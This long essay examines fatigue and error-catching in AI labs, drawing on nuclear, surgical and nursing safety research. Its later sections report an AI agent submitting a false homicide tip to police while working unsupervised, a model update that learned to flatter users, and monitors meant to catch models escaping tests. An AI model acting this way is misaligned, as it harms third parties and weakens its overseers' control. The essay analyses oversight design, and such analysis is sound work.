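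Quigley had asked for limits on everyone subject to the industry's drug and alcohol rules. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*, companies objected that many of these people could hardly cause an accident. They gave the example of an engineer who miscalculates the load on an emergency generator. A second engineer must check the calculation independently and a third person must approve it. The NRC therefore limited the rule to operators, maintenance workers, guards and certain emergency staff, such as firefighters.

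A plant can waive the limits for one person if it meets the conditions in the eCFR's *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions*. A senior manager or the shift manager must first decide that the extra work is necessary to prevent or reduce a danger to safety, or to keep the site secure. A trained supervisor must then assess the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The supervisor considers the person's hours over at least the past 14 days, the time of day and what could go wrong if the person's attention slips. The plant must record its reasons.

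Supervisors at nuclear plants also carry out fatigue assessments when someone seems drowsy, reports being too tired or is involved in certain accidents. After an accident, the eCFR's *§ 26.211 Fatigue assessments* bars anyone who directed the work from assessing the people involved. It also forbids plants from concluding that someone is fit for work solely because their hours were within the limits. A worker whose hours were legal may still have been up all night with a sick child.

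The eCFR's *§ 26.203 General provisions* requires plants to keep records of working hours for at least three years and report their waivers to the NRC annually. Lochbaum cites an NRC analysis that found more than 7,500 waivers a year at some plants in 2000, under the old guidelines. All the country's reactors together had 3,800 in 2010 and 338 in 2015. The drop is good evidence that managers learned to plan shifts within the limits, but part of it may come from easier rules. In 2011 the NRC introduced the 54-hour average as an alternative to fixed days off (Federal Register, 2011).

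It is much harder to say whether the plants became safer. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) counted ten near misses at American reactors in 2015, down from 19 a year in 2010 and 2011. A near miss here is a problem that may make a meltdown at least ten times as likely. Waivers and near misses fell together, but the count doesn't link any near miss to working hours, and faulty repairs caused four of the ten. Plants made many other safety changes after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

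The law firm Pillsbury reports that in June 2026 the NRC proposed letting plants replace the usual hours limits with other fatigue controls for up to 60 days if outside conditions force staff to stay on site.

### Hours limits at an AI lab

On-call work and live monitoring of tests have start times, end times and people who can take over, so a lab could limit the hours much as airlines and nuclear plants do. Such limits would severely restrict the reported launch pushes. Someone who works 90 hours in six days, or 15 hours a day, would break the nuclear limit of 26 hours in 48 on the second day. Spread over seven days, the same hours would break the 72-hour limit on the sixth day.

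A lab would have to decide how to count calls at night. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* explains that up to 30 minutes of unscheduled calls at home during a break need not count as work. That is reasonable for a plant worker who gets an occasional question, but an on-call responder who took ten-minute calls at one, three and five in the morning would be counted as having had a full break despite getting very little sleep. The pilots' rule suits responders better because it protects the chance to sleep. Under a similar rule, a responder who finished handling an alarm at 4 a.m. would not start work again until 2 p.m.

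Airline pilots on reserve may wait at most 14 hours to be called in, and a long wait shortens the duty that can follow. To follow such a rule, a lab whose responders carry a pager for a whole week would need more people, and still more if an incident lasted for days. Nuclear plants may ignore their limits on work hours in an emergency, but that is when a lab most needs its responders to be alert.

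A lab could easily record hours, since its systems already log when people sign in, answer pages and approve changes. The greater danger is that evaluators with capped hours would rush, as some truck drivers apparently did. If a model arrived three days late and the launch date stayed the same, they might skip repeat runs or read fewer transcripts, and the time logs would not show it. A lab could guard against this by delaying the launch by three days and recording which planned tests people dropped.

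Chief executives have no clear shifts. They think about a release in the shower and discuss it over dinner, and a deputy can't simply take over at ten in the evening. Even the nuclear rule doesn't count voluntary study after hours as working hours. The 48-hour limit on the working week in Britain and Europe covers many employees at labs there but exempts executives who control their own time.

The NRC left engineers out of its rule because other people had to check and approve their work. That reason applies to a chief executive's release decision only if someone independent reviews it and can reject it. If the chief executive can overrule everyone else, the argument for an exemption fails, although a weekly cap on hours would still be nearly impossible to enforce.

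A lab could instead restrict when executives make the decision. It might require anyone approving a release to have had a night's sleep first, and ask a colleague to review the person's work over the previous two weeks, as a nuclear supervisor does. This would delay the decision by a few hours. The colleague would need some protection, since few employees would want to tell the chief executive to rest first.

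It is unclear whether anyone has formally proposed duty-hour limits for AI labs. The nuclear rule on waivers may be the most useful part to copy, because it allows exceptions for safety and security but not to meet a schedule. Under the nuclear rules, the 20-hour days reported during GPT-4o testing in 2024 would have exceeded the 16-hour limit, and OpenAI could not have used the date of Google's conference to justify a waiver.

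## Checklists, handovers and second reviewers

A limit on working hours can keep some tired people away from decisions, but a chief executive in the fifth week of a launch will probably keep making them. An organisation can also accept that people will be tired and try to catch their mistakes. Hospitals have tested three ways of doing this: doctors hand over patients in a fixed format, surgical teams go through a checklist aloud, and a second nurse checks a medicine before the first gives it.

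### Handovers in a fixed format

Shorter shifts mean more handovers, so a safer way to hand over patients would also make limits on hours more useful. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, 2014) tested a handover format called I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Christopher Landrigan, who led the Boston and ROSTERS trials of shorter shifts, was a co-author.

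The departing doctor covers the first four points, and the arriving doctor covers the last. The right-hand column is an invented example of how an on-call responder at an AI lab might use the same format.

| Letter | Meaning | Invented example from an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| I | Illness severity | Serious. Safeguards are off and agents have scanned the network. |
| P | Patient summary | The run began on Thursday. Another team saw similar behaviour last month. |
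| A | Action list | Find out by 6 p.m. what access the agents have gained. |
| S | Situation awareness and contingency plans | If an agent reaches another machine, stop the run without asking anyone. |
| S | Synthesis by receiver | The next responder repeats all this back and asks questions. |

A handover format with fixed headings should make people who are short of sleep less likely to leave out something important. Tired people also remember less of what they have just learned, so a written note should help them later in the shift. Repeating the handover back exposes misunderstandings while the colleague who gave it is still there.

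Besides changing the handover format, the hospitals gave trainee doctors a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, had senior doctors watch handovers and give feedback, and put up posters reminding everyone to keep up the new practice. Starmer's team counted errors for six months beforehand and for the same six months of the year afterwards. Nurses searched the records for suspected errors, and two doctors classified each one without knowing which period it came from.

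Errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Errors that harmed a patient fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests the patients had not simply become easier to treat.

This is good evidence, but the study had no control group, and the nurses who searched for errors knew whether the new format was in use. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to none. Better handovers are unlikely to have eliminated them, so staff may have recorded errors differently in the second period. Medication errors, about half the total, did not clearly change.

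Error rates clearly fell at six of the nine hospitals. At the other three, the change could be due to chance, even though their doctors also gave better handovers. Much of the overall fall came from the two hospitals that began with by far the most errors. Without them, errors fell by about 13%. Leaving out two of the most successful hospitals is a harsh test, but a lab whose handovers are already decent should expect a reduction closer to 13%.

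Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better results for patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung et al., 2022) found that handovers stayed better for 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly. People also tend to slip back into old habits. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96%. It is less clear how well the format lasts among experienced doctors, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. Experienced doctors resemble a lab's senior staff more than trainees do.

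A lab could build the five headings into the software it already uses for alerts. That would improve handovers between shifts, but a form only helps if the team knows who should receive it. It might not have been enough at OpenAI in 2026, where a discovery one team made in May had still not registered in July with the leaders responsible for incidents.

### The surgical checklist

Teams use checklists to remember steps that everyone already knows, and handovers to pass on what one person knows. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania.

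The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Members confirm aloud who the patient is, whether the patient has allergies, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and whether all the sponges and needles are accounted for. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and then the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses take turns going over their concerns. Having a turn to speak makes it harder to stay silent, as people did at the end of the Challenger teleconference.

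After eight hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The study covered about 7,700 patients but had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed.

Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57% with the checklist. At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, which accounts for more than a third of the overall decline. Much of that hospital's improvement may be due to a single step that staff had been neglecting. They had been giving antibiotics on time to 30% of the patients who needed them, and this rose to 96%.

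Staff at another hospital already took all six steps for 94% of patients, and that figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Pausing to talk may have helped, or staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied. Haynes and colleagues could not rule out this second explanation, known as the Hawthorne effect.

### Why the checklist achieved less in Ontario

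Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before the checklist was introduced with three months after, at 101 hospitals. Among more than 200,000 operations, deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

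Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop the checklist, replied that the study covered too few deaths, measured results too soon and did not check whether surgeons were really using the list.

The complaint about too few deaths is only partly right. The Ontario results are compatible with effects from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That rules out the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, but not the 18% reduction that Gawande cites from 74 American veterans' hospitals, where staff also had a day of team training. Urbach and colleagues found similar results when they tried longer periods, which weakens the complaint about timing.

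Gawande's best point is that hospitals' reports can overstate how much the checklist is used. Ontario's hospitals assessed themselves and reported using it in 92% of operations at first and at least 98% later. Nearly all British hospitals also reported adopting it, but according to Gawande, observers then saw teams follow its critical elements in just 9% of cases. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compares video of 45 operations in one operating room with the patients' records. The video showed that staff held the first two pauses every time but completed only 47% of the items, while the records showed 89% completed.

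Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole checklist for 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for those patients and rose by 57% for patients whose teams did not use the checklist at all. These figures greatly exaggerate the checklist's effect, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip it, which puts the patients in most danger in the group without it.

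"If you don't use it, it doesn't work," Gawande writes. That is true, but it also makes it hard to prove that the checklist is ineffective, because supporters can blame any disappointing result on poor use. A government can only order hospitals to adopt a list, as a regulator can only order shorter shifts, and Ontario is the better guide to what an order achieves by itself. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies and found mixed results. Haugen (2019) considers the quality of implementation decisive.

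A checklist before each release would probably help an AI lab most if its evaluators often skip useful steps when rushed, such as repeating a test that gave a surprising result. Exhausted people can tick boxes without doing the work, so somebody should compare a sample of the ticks with the computer logs. The checklist would do little against dangers that its writers didn't foresee.

### Double-checking medicines

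According to Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, US hospitals began double-checking medicines in the 1960s, borrowing the idea of redundancy from engineering. A second nurse confirms the drug and dose before the first nurse gives the drug to the patient. For the check to be independent, the second nurse has to work out the correct drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer.

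Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses did one for only 1% of those. For 93%, they shared information while checking. If one nurse holds up a vial and says "ten milligrams of morphine, yes?", the other is likely to see what the first one expects.

When double-checking was required, nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses if they completed the check and 71 if they skipped it or did not finish. Few doses went without a full check, so the comparison is imprecise and a moderate benefit remains possible. Only 36 checks were independent, so it also provides almost no evidence about independent checks. When a second check was optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses if they chose to do one and 37 if they did not. They may have known when they needed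 help, or the nurses who asked for a check may have been more careful in general.

Simulations can test independent checks properly. In a later trial by Westbrook's team, 82 nurses worked through sets of medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. The nurses found 66% of the errors when checking alone and 78% when two nurses checked independently. Only experienced nurses clearly benefited; their detection rate rose from 63% to 83%.

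Westbrook's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* reports instead that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure apparently describes only the first nurse in each pair, who tended to make less effort when somebody else was going to check, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Even so, the two nurses together found more errors than one nurse alone, so the trial is more favourable to independent checks than the article suggests.

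Other evidence is mixed. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), pairs of nurses also caught more planted errors than single nurses, but most pairs still missed them. *Double checking the administration of medicines*, a review of research up to 2010, found only one randomised trial in real clinical work, in which errors fell significantly. A later review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, judged the evidence insufficient.

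A second check also takes about six to nine minutes of the second nurse's time, and Westbrook estimates that these checks use some 300 nursing hours a day at one hospital. An American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks of high-risk medicines and saw no increase in reported errors, though staff don't report every error. In Britain, Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (2026) sets out a study of how hospitals could stop doing unnecessary double-checks. Time is a weaker objection to double-checking release decisions at an AI lab, because a lab makes far fewer of them than a hospital gives doses.

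### The arithmetic of two reviewers

A second check often helps little, though in theory it should help a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer at an AI lab misses a serious fault in a model with probability 0.05, or 50 times in 1,000. If a second reviewer is equally good and completely independent, both miss it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 2.5 times in 1,000.

If fatigue doubles each reviewer's miss rate from 0.05 to 0.10, two independent reviewers both miss the fault with probability 0.01. That is four times the rate for two rested reviewers, but still one-fifth the rate for one rested reviewer. If reviewers really were independent, a lab could worry much less about how they slept.

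In practice, reviewers often miss the same fault for the same reason. This is common-cause failure, and a simple formula can allow for it. Call each reviewer's miss rate *p*, and let *b* be the fraction of misses that come from a cause the two share. A shared cause makes both miss the fault together, with probability *bp*. Each also misses it for separate reasons with probability (1 − *b*)*p*, and the chance that both do so is the square of that. Added together:

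Probability that both miss the fault = *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)²

If *b* is 0.3 and both reviewers are rested, the shared part is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The separate part is 0.035 squared, or about 0.001, so the total is about 0.016. If both are tired, the shared part is 0.03 and the separate part is about 0.005, so the total is about 0.035.

| Fraction of misses with a shared cause (*b*) | Faults missed by two rested reviewers, per 1,000 | Faults missed by two tired reviewers, per 1,000 |
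|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 35 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 62 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 |

With these numbers, independence matters more than rest. Two tired but independent reviewers miss 10 faults in 1,000, while two rested reviewers who share 30% of their misses (*b* = 0.3) miss 16. Once *b* rises above about 0.47, two tired reviewers miss more faults than a single rested one.

Adding reviewers barely helps if they miss faults for the same reasons. A third rested reviewer would reduce missed faults only from about 16 to 15 in 1,000, because the remaining 15 come from causes that affect all three reviewers.

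The formula also gives a rough idea of how independent the nurses in the simulation were. Working alone, they missed 34% of the planted errors. Two fully independent nurses should have missed about 12% (34% of 34%), but the pairs missed 22%. That corresponds to a *b* of about 0.6, even though the nurses were following a procedure designed to keep them independent. Social loafing explains some of the gap, because it made individual nurses less careful. Some errors were probably also harder for everyone to spot. A *b* of 0.3 may therefore be optimistic for a lab.

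### What reviewers share

Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) notes that "correlated failures don't multiply." In its example, the second nurse works the same shift as the first, has the same workload and looks at the same vial. Reviewers at an AI lab are likely to share the same deadline, data and boss.

If both reviewers have until Friday, both will probably drop the test that takes two weeks, and both will then miss any fault that only this test would reveal. They are also likely to have worked late on the same nights. A launch push can therefore raise both *p* and *b*, which is worse than doubling *p* alone. If *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and *b* from 0.3 to 0.6, the number of faults that both reviewers miss rises from 16 to 62 in 1,000.

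A second review can be nearly worthless if both reviewers see the same data. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 10,000, and both reviewers read the same 500 transcripts. There is about a 95% chance that none of them contains the behaviour, in which case neither reviewer can find it, however skilled or well rested. Reading different transcripts would double the number covered, though 1,000 is still far too few to find the behaviour reliably. It is even worse if the second reviewer relies on a summary written by the first, because the summary leaves out whatever the first reviewer did not notice.

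A shared boss affects what people conclude from the data and what they are willing to say. Two reviewers who know their manager wants to launch, and who depend on that manager for promotion, may both interpret a doubtful result in favor of launching. For the same reason, the votes of Thiokol's four executives before the Challenger launch probably gave little more assurance than one vote would have.

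### What makes a second check worth having

A lab can lower *b* by giving the second reviewer separate evidence. The reviewer would choose which raw transcripts to read, or run a different test for the same danger, and would write down a conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's. People find it hard to ignore an answer they have already heard. In the hospital study, the nurses shared information during almost every required check, even though this was against policy.

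The second reviewer also needs a separate schedule. Someone from another project, who has not spent the past month preparing the launch, is more likely to be rested and has less reason to hurry. If they are independent, a tired reviewer and a rested one both miss the fault 5 times in 1,000, half as often as two tired reviewers. The extra rest does little good if the reviewer gets the model two days before the launch and has to work through both nights.

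Neither of these improvements helps unless someone acts on what the reviewers find. Two rested reviewers with a *b* of 0.3 find about 98% of faults, but if leaders follow their warnings only half the time, about 51% of faulty models are still released. A single rested reviewer who could stop a release would let through only 5%. More reviewers without authority would not have helped much at Thiokol or before OpenAI's flattering update, because people had already raised doubts both times.

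Reviewers with the authority to stop a release will sometimes block a sound one. If two independent reviewers would each wrongly block 5% of sound releases, and either can stop a release, together they would block nearly 10%. A lab could limit the effect of these mistakes by treating a block as a pause until a third person has looked at the evidence, provided that this person isn't the executive who set the launch date.

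Good handovers can also make second checks less independent. With I-PASS, the outgoing person tells the incoming one as much as possible, including how serious the situation seems. A responder who starts a shift by hearing that last night's alert was harmless will probably look at it less critically. The outgoing responder could pass on the facts first, then ask for the incoming responder's view before giving their own. This might add a few minutes to a handover, so a lab could reserve it for alerts that would be dangerous to misjudge.

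## When people review AI work all day

People at AI labs increasingly check work done by machines. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it sells shares to the public, is dated 26 October. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that an amended version discloses that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The business-AI company SmarterX reports an earlier Anthropic figure of about eight times for the second quarter. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, since a more than fivefold rise in one quarter would be extraordinary.

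An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need over 22 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace, so people must be reading only a small part of it closely. Some of the extra code may be harmless, such as throwaway scripts, but 金融界 reports that Claude now also takes part in experiments, model evaluations and security audits. If Claude makes a mistake in an evaluation, a lab could misjudge whether a model is safe.

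### Why rested people miss things

During the Second World War, radar operators on long watches failed to notice signs of submarines. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having volunteers watch a clock-like device whose pointer moved one small step every second. They had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed more of these double jumps as the two-hour session went on, and most of the decline came within the first hour. The experiment is the classic demonstration of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, which can affect people who aren't short of sleep.

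Watching a live feed from an AI test is a similar job. Reviewing code or transcripts is less so, because people can reread them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. It can affect a reviewer's first case of the morning, so breaks are unlikely to cure it. Reviewers who get too many requests may also develop approval fatigue, a drift towards approving requests without examining them. They may have learned that the answer is nearly always yes, so approval fatigue, unlike decision fatigue, doesn't imply that they have used up a mental resource.

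### Hidden faults in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check code written by an AI agent. The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each received six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic check fail in two, and passed the check but had a hidden fault in two. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

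Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did some checking beyond the required step, but they produced evidence that could reveal the fault only 35 times, and in five of those they didn't recognise it. One program, for example, left out refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this. A reviewer had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance wasn't zero.

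Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because participants fixed 51% of hidden faults in the second half of the session and only 28% in the first. They had seen their results in between, which may have taught them to check more carefully. One success may also make people relax. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference could easily be a fluke of who they were and which tasks they got.

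Lab staff should do better than these participants, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%. But each task involved a single function, and lab staff review far larger programs.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that people who stop doing a task lose the skill they need to judge it, and that they get less practice as agents become more capable. This is a position paper that draws on earlier research, not an experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how much people used AI agents and how many hidden faults they fixed, which counts slightly against a rapid loss of skill, but their study of 36 people could easily have missed a gradual loss.

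Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company uses reviewers' approval as a sign of good work when training a model, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to produce work that is easy to approve. Something similar happened in 2025 with an OpenAI update that flattered users, whose thumbs-up ratings had rewarded agreeable answers.

### What a 97% approval rate means

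Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose 30 requests in 1,000 deserve a refusal. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the requests, but so would someone who refused 30 at random and caught only about one of the bad ones. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were willing to say no, though people can reject a plan just because they would do the job differently.

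Users' settings are better evidence that they had tired of Claude's permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had set standing rules that let Claude run nearly any command without asking.

To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline looks like approval fatigue, though someone who has seen 50 harmless requests also has some reason to expect another harmless one.

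The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also published the result to justify changing its product, which now lets software approve most actions. An engineer whose own systems are at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%, but nobody has published a comparable figure for lab staff.

### A false tip to the police

Sometimes nobody reviews an AI agent's actions as they happen. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the killings.

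The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic may have discovered the tip earlier, so the company was unaware of it for at most 81 days.

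There is no sign that a tired reviewer overlooked the tip. Unlike OpenAI's agents in June 2026, Claude doesn't seem to have set off an alarm. Better-rested staff would have made no difference if nobody was looking. A rule requiring Claude to ask before sending anything to a public authority would have given someone a single request well worth reading.

### Fewer requests, breaks and planted errors

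Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving people's attention for the decisions that need it. Software can do much of the sorting. In Claude Code, a quick first check blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second check of the blocked actions cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

Suppose a lab's agents take 10,000 actions in a week, 20 of them dangerous, and a person reviews only what the software flags.

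| What the person reviews | Requests to read | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions the person never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Flags from the quick judgment | 867 | 19 | 1 |
| Flags that remain after the second look | 57 | 17 | 3 |

Someone who reads 57 requests a week, nearly a third of them dangerous, has good reason to stay alert. A person who read all 10,000 and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, would stop about three. The person with 57 requests could stop as many by catching only one in six of the dangerous ones. The table is rough because Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate after the second look could be from about 9% to 30%.

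Rotation has the oldest supporting evidence. Mackworth's volunteers largely kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off. A lab could do the same for people who monitor live tests, though this would mean more handovers. A lab would probably gain less from rotating people whose work is varied, since a morning of calls barely changed the ratings of the Swedish telephone nurses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers also do some of the work without AI to maintain their skills.

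A lab can test how well reviewers are checking by planting known errors in the work and seeing whether they find them. An approval rate can't show this. Ten reviewers who each received two planted errors a day would produce 100 results in a working week, enough to tell a team that catches 90% from one that catches 60%. Planting errors also makes faults less rare, so reviewers have more reason to look. But the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers may also resent it as surveillance, especially if managers use the results to judge their performance. A lab could avoid some of this resentment by reporting results for the whole team and cutting the workload after a bad week.

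None of this helps much if the reviewer wants to approve the work. An engineer who has waited all night for an agent to finish benefits from approving its next step, so Mitchell and colleagues propose giving the review to someone who wouldn't benefit. That person also needs the power to refuse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to prevent it.

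A separate reviewer would be too slow for the dozens or hundreds of commands a programmer may approve in a day, but the delay would be easy to tolerate for a few actions a week, such as giving an agent internet access.

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from research on other kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues did not test the remedies on people who oversee AI agents.

### Monitors that never tire

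A lab could also let AI do most of the reviewing. An AI monitor works as well at four in the morning as at ten, and it can look at every action. Anthropic's software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Software like this could do much of the work of people who sort alerts, so they could sleep through most nights.

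Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for the company's own tests. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The monitor might not have stopped the police tip, though, because Claude was supposed to be working on web pages.

The main objection to AI monitors is that they may share blind spots with the people or models around them. Anthropic's figures for the paid testers give some evidence of this. The software missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the software caught. Some commands were presumably harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous. Requiring both the software and the tester to approve a command would have raised the share caught only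 from 89.0% to 89.6%.

An AI monitor may have even more in common with the AI it checks. The one in Claude Code is a version of Claude. Anthropic tries to keep it independent by showing it what the user asked for and what Claude is about to do, but not Claude's explanations. The monitor did worse when Anthropic also showed it Claude's messages and the results of earlier actions.

An AI monitor doesn't get tired, but it can make the same mistake every time. Suppose a person misses a type of dangerous action 30% of the time, more or less at random. If an agent takes that action five times, the chance that the person misses all five is about 0.2%. A monitor that can't detect the action will miss it every time. People have lasting blind spots too, as NASA's managers did about the O-rings, but a lab may run copies of one monitor on all its tests at once, so a single blind spot could affect every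 test.

Having people spot-check what the software has cleared would help only a little. In the example with 10,000 actions, the software clears about 9,940, including three dangerous ones. A person who read 200 of them at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing even one of the three. Reviewing the actions that could do the most damage, whether or not the monitor flagged them, would be more useful. Anthropic similarly recommends that its customers still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

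## Rules at AI labs that limit what one person can decide

A review of risky changes protects a company only if nobody can skip it. In May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had a review process for changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its chatbot Grok's answers on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone bypassed the review and changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement in VentureBeat. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

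Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that whoever made the unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt had circumvented its existing code review. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts and to add checks so that employees could not change them without review. It also promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automatic systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI did not explain how the person was able to make the change, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out.

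The time of the change is not evidence of fatigue. xAI did not say who made it, and that person may have been in another time zone or have chosen an hour when few colleagues were watching.

Something similar had happened three months earlier, in February, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). Users found the instruction because they could already read Grok's prompts.

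Publishing prompts and monitoring answers can only reveal a bad change after someone has made it, and the monitoring team has to be awake and paying attention. Software that blocks every change until a second person approves it would work better, because it stops a malicious, careless or sleep-deprived employee from making a change alone. The company would need an emergency procedure for urgent repairs, but that could also require two people.

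A lab can test its rules for bigger decisions by asking whether they would still work if the chief executive or the head of safety were exhausted.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the lower one, High, OpenAI does not release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

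OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (2024), Peters reported that the committee had gained the authority to delay launches over safety concerns.

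When a model crosses a threshold, safeguards are automatically required, but people decide whether they are good enough. In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating did not rule out a release, and OpenAI described stronger safeguards that would accompany one.

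If OpenAI's leaders are exhausted, they can still follow the advisory group's recommendation with little thought, but the danger is that they reject it. The committee could then delay the launch only if its members heard about the disagreement in time. Before the Challenger launch, the officials with final authority never learned that engineers had objected. OpenAI's procedure would pass the test more clearly if every rejected recommendation went straight to the committee and the launch had to wait for its answer.

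Before its 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, Fortune (2025) reported, it might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts were split, and several commended the company for publishing the update at all. A rival's launch is likely to bring long hours and deadline pressure, so the exception may apply when leaders are tired and a firm rule would be useful.

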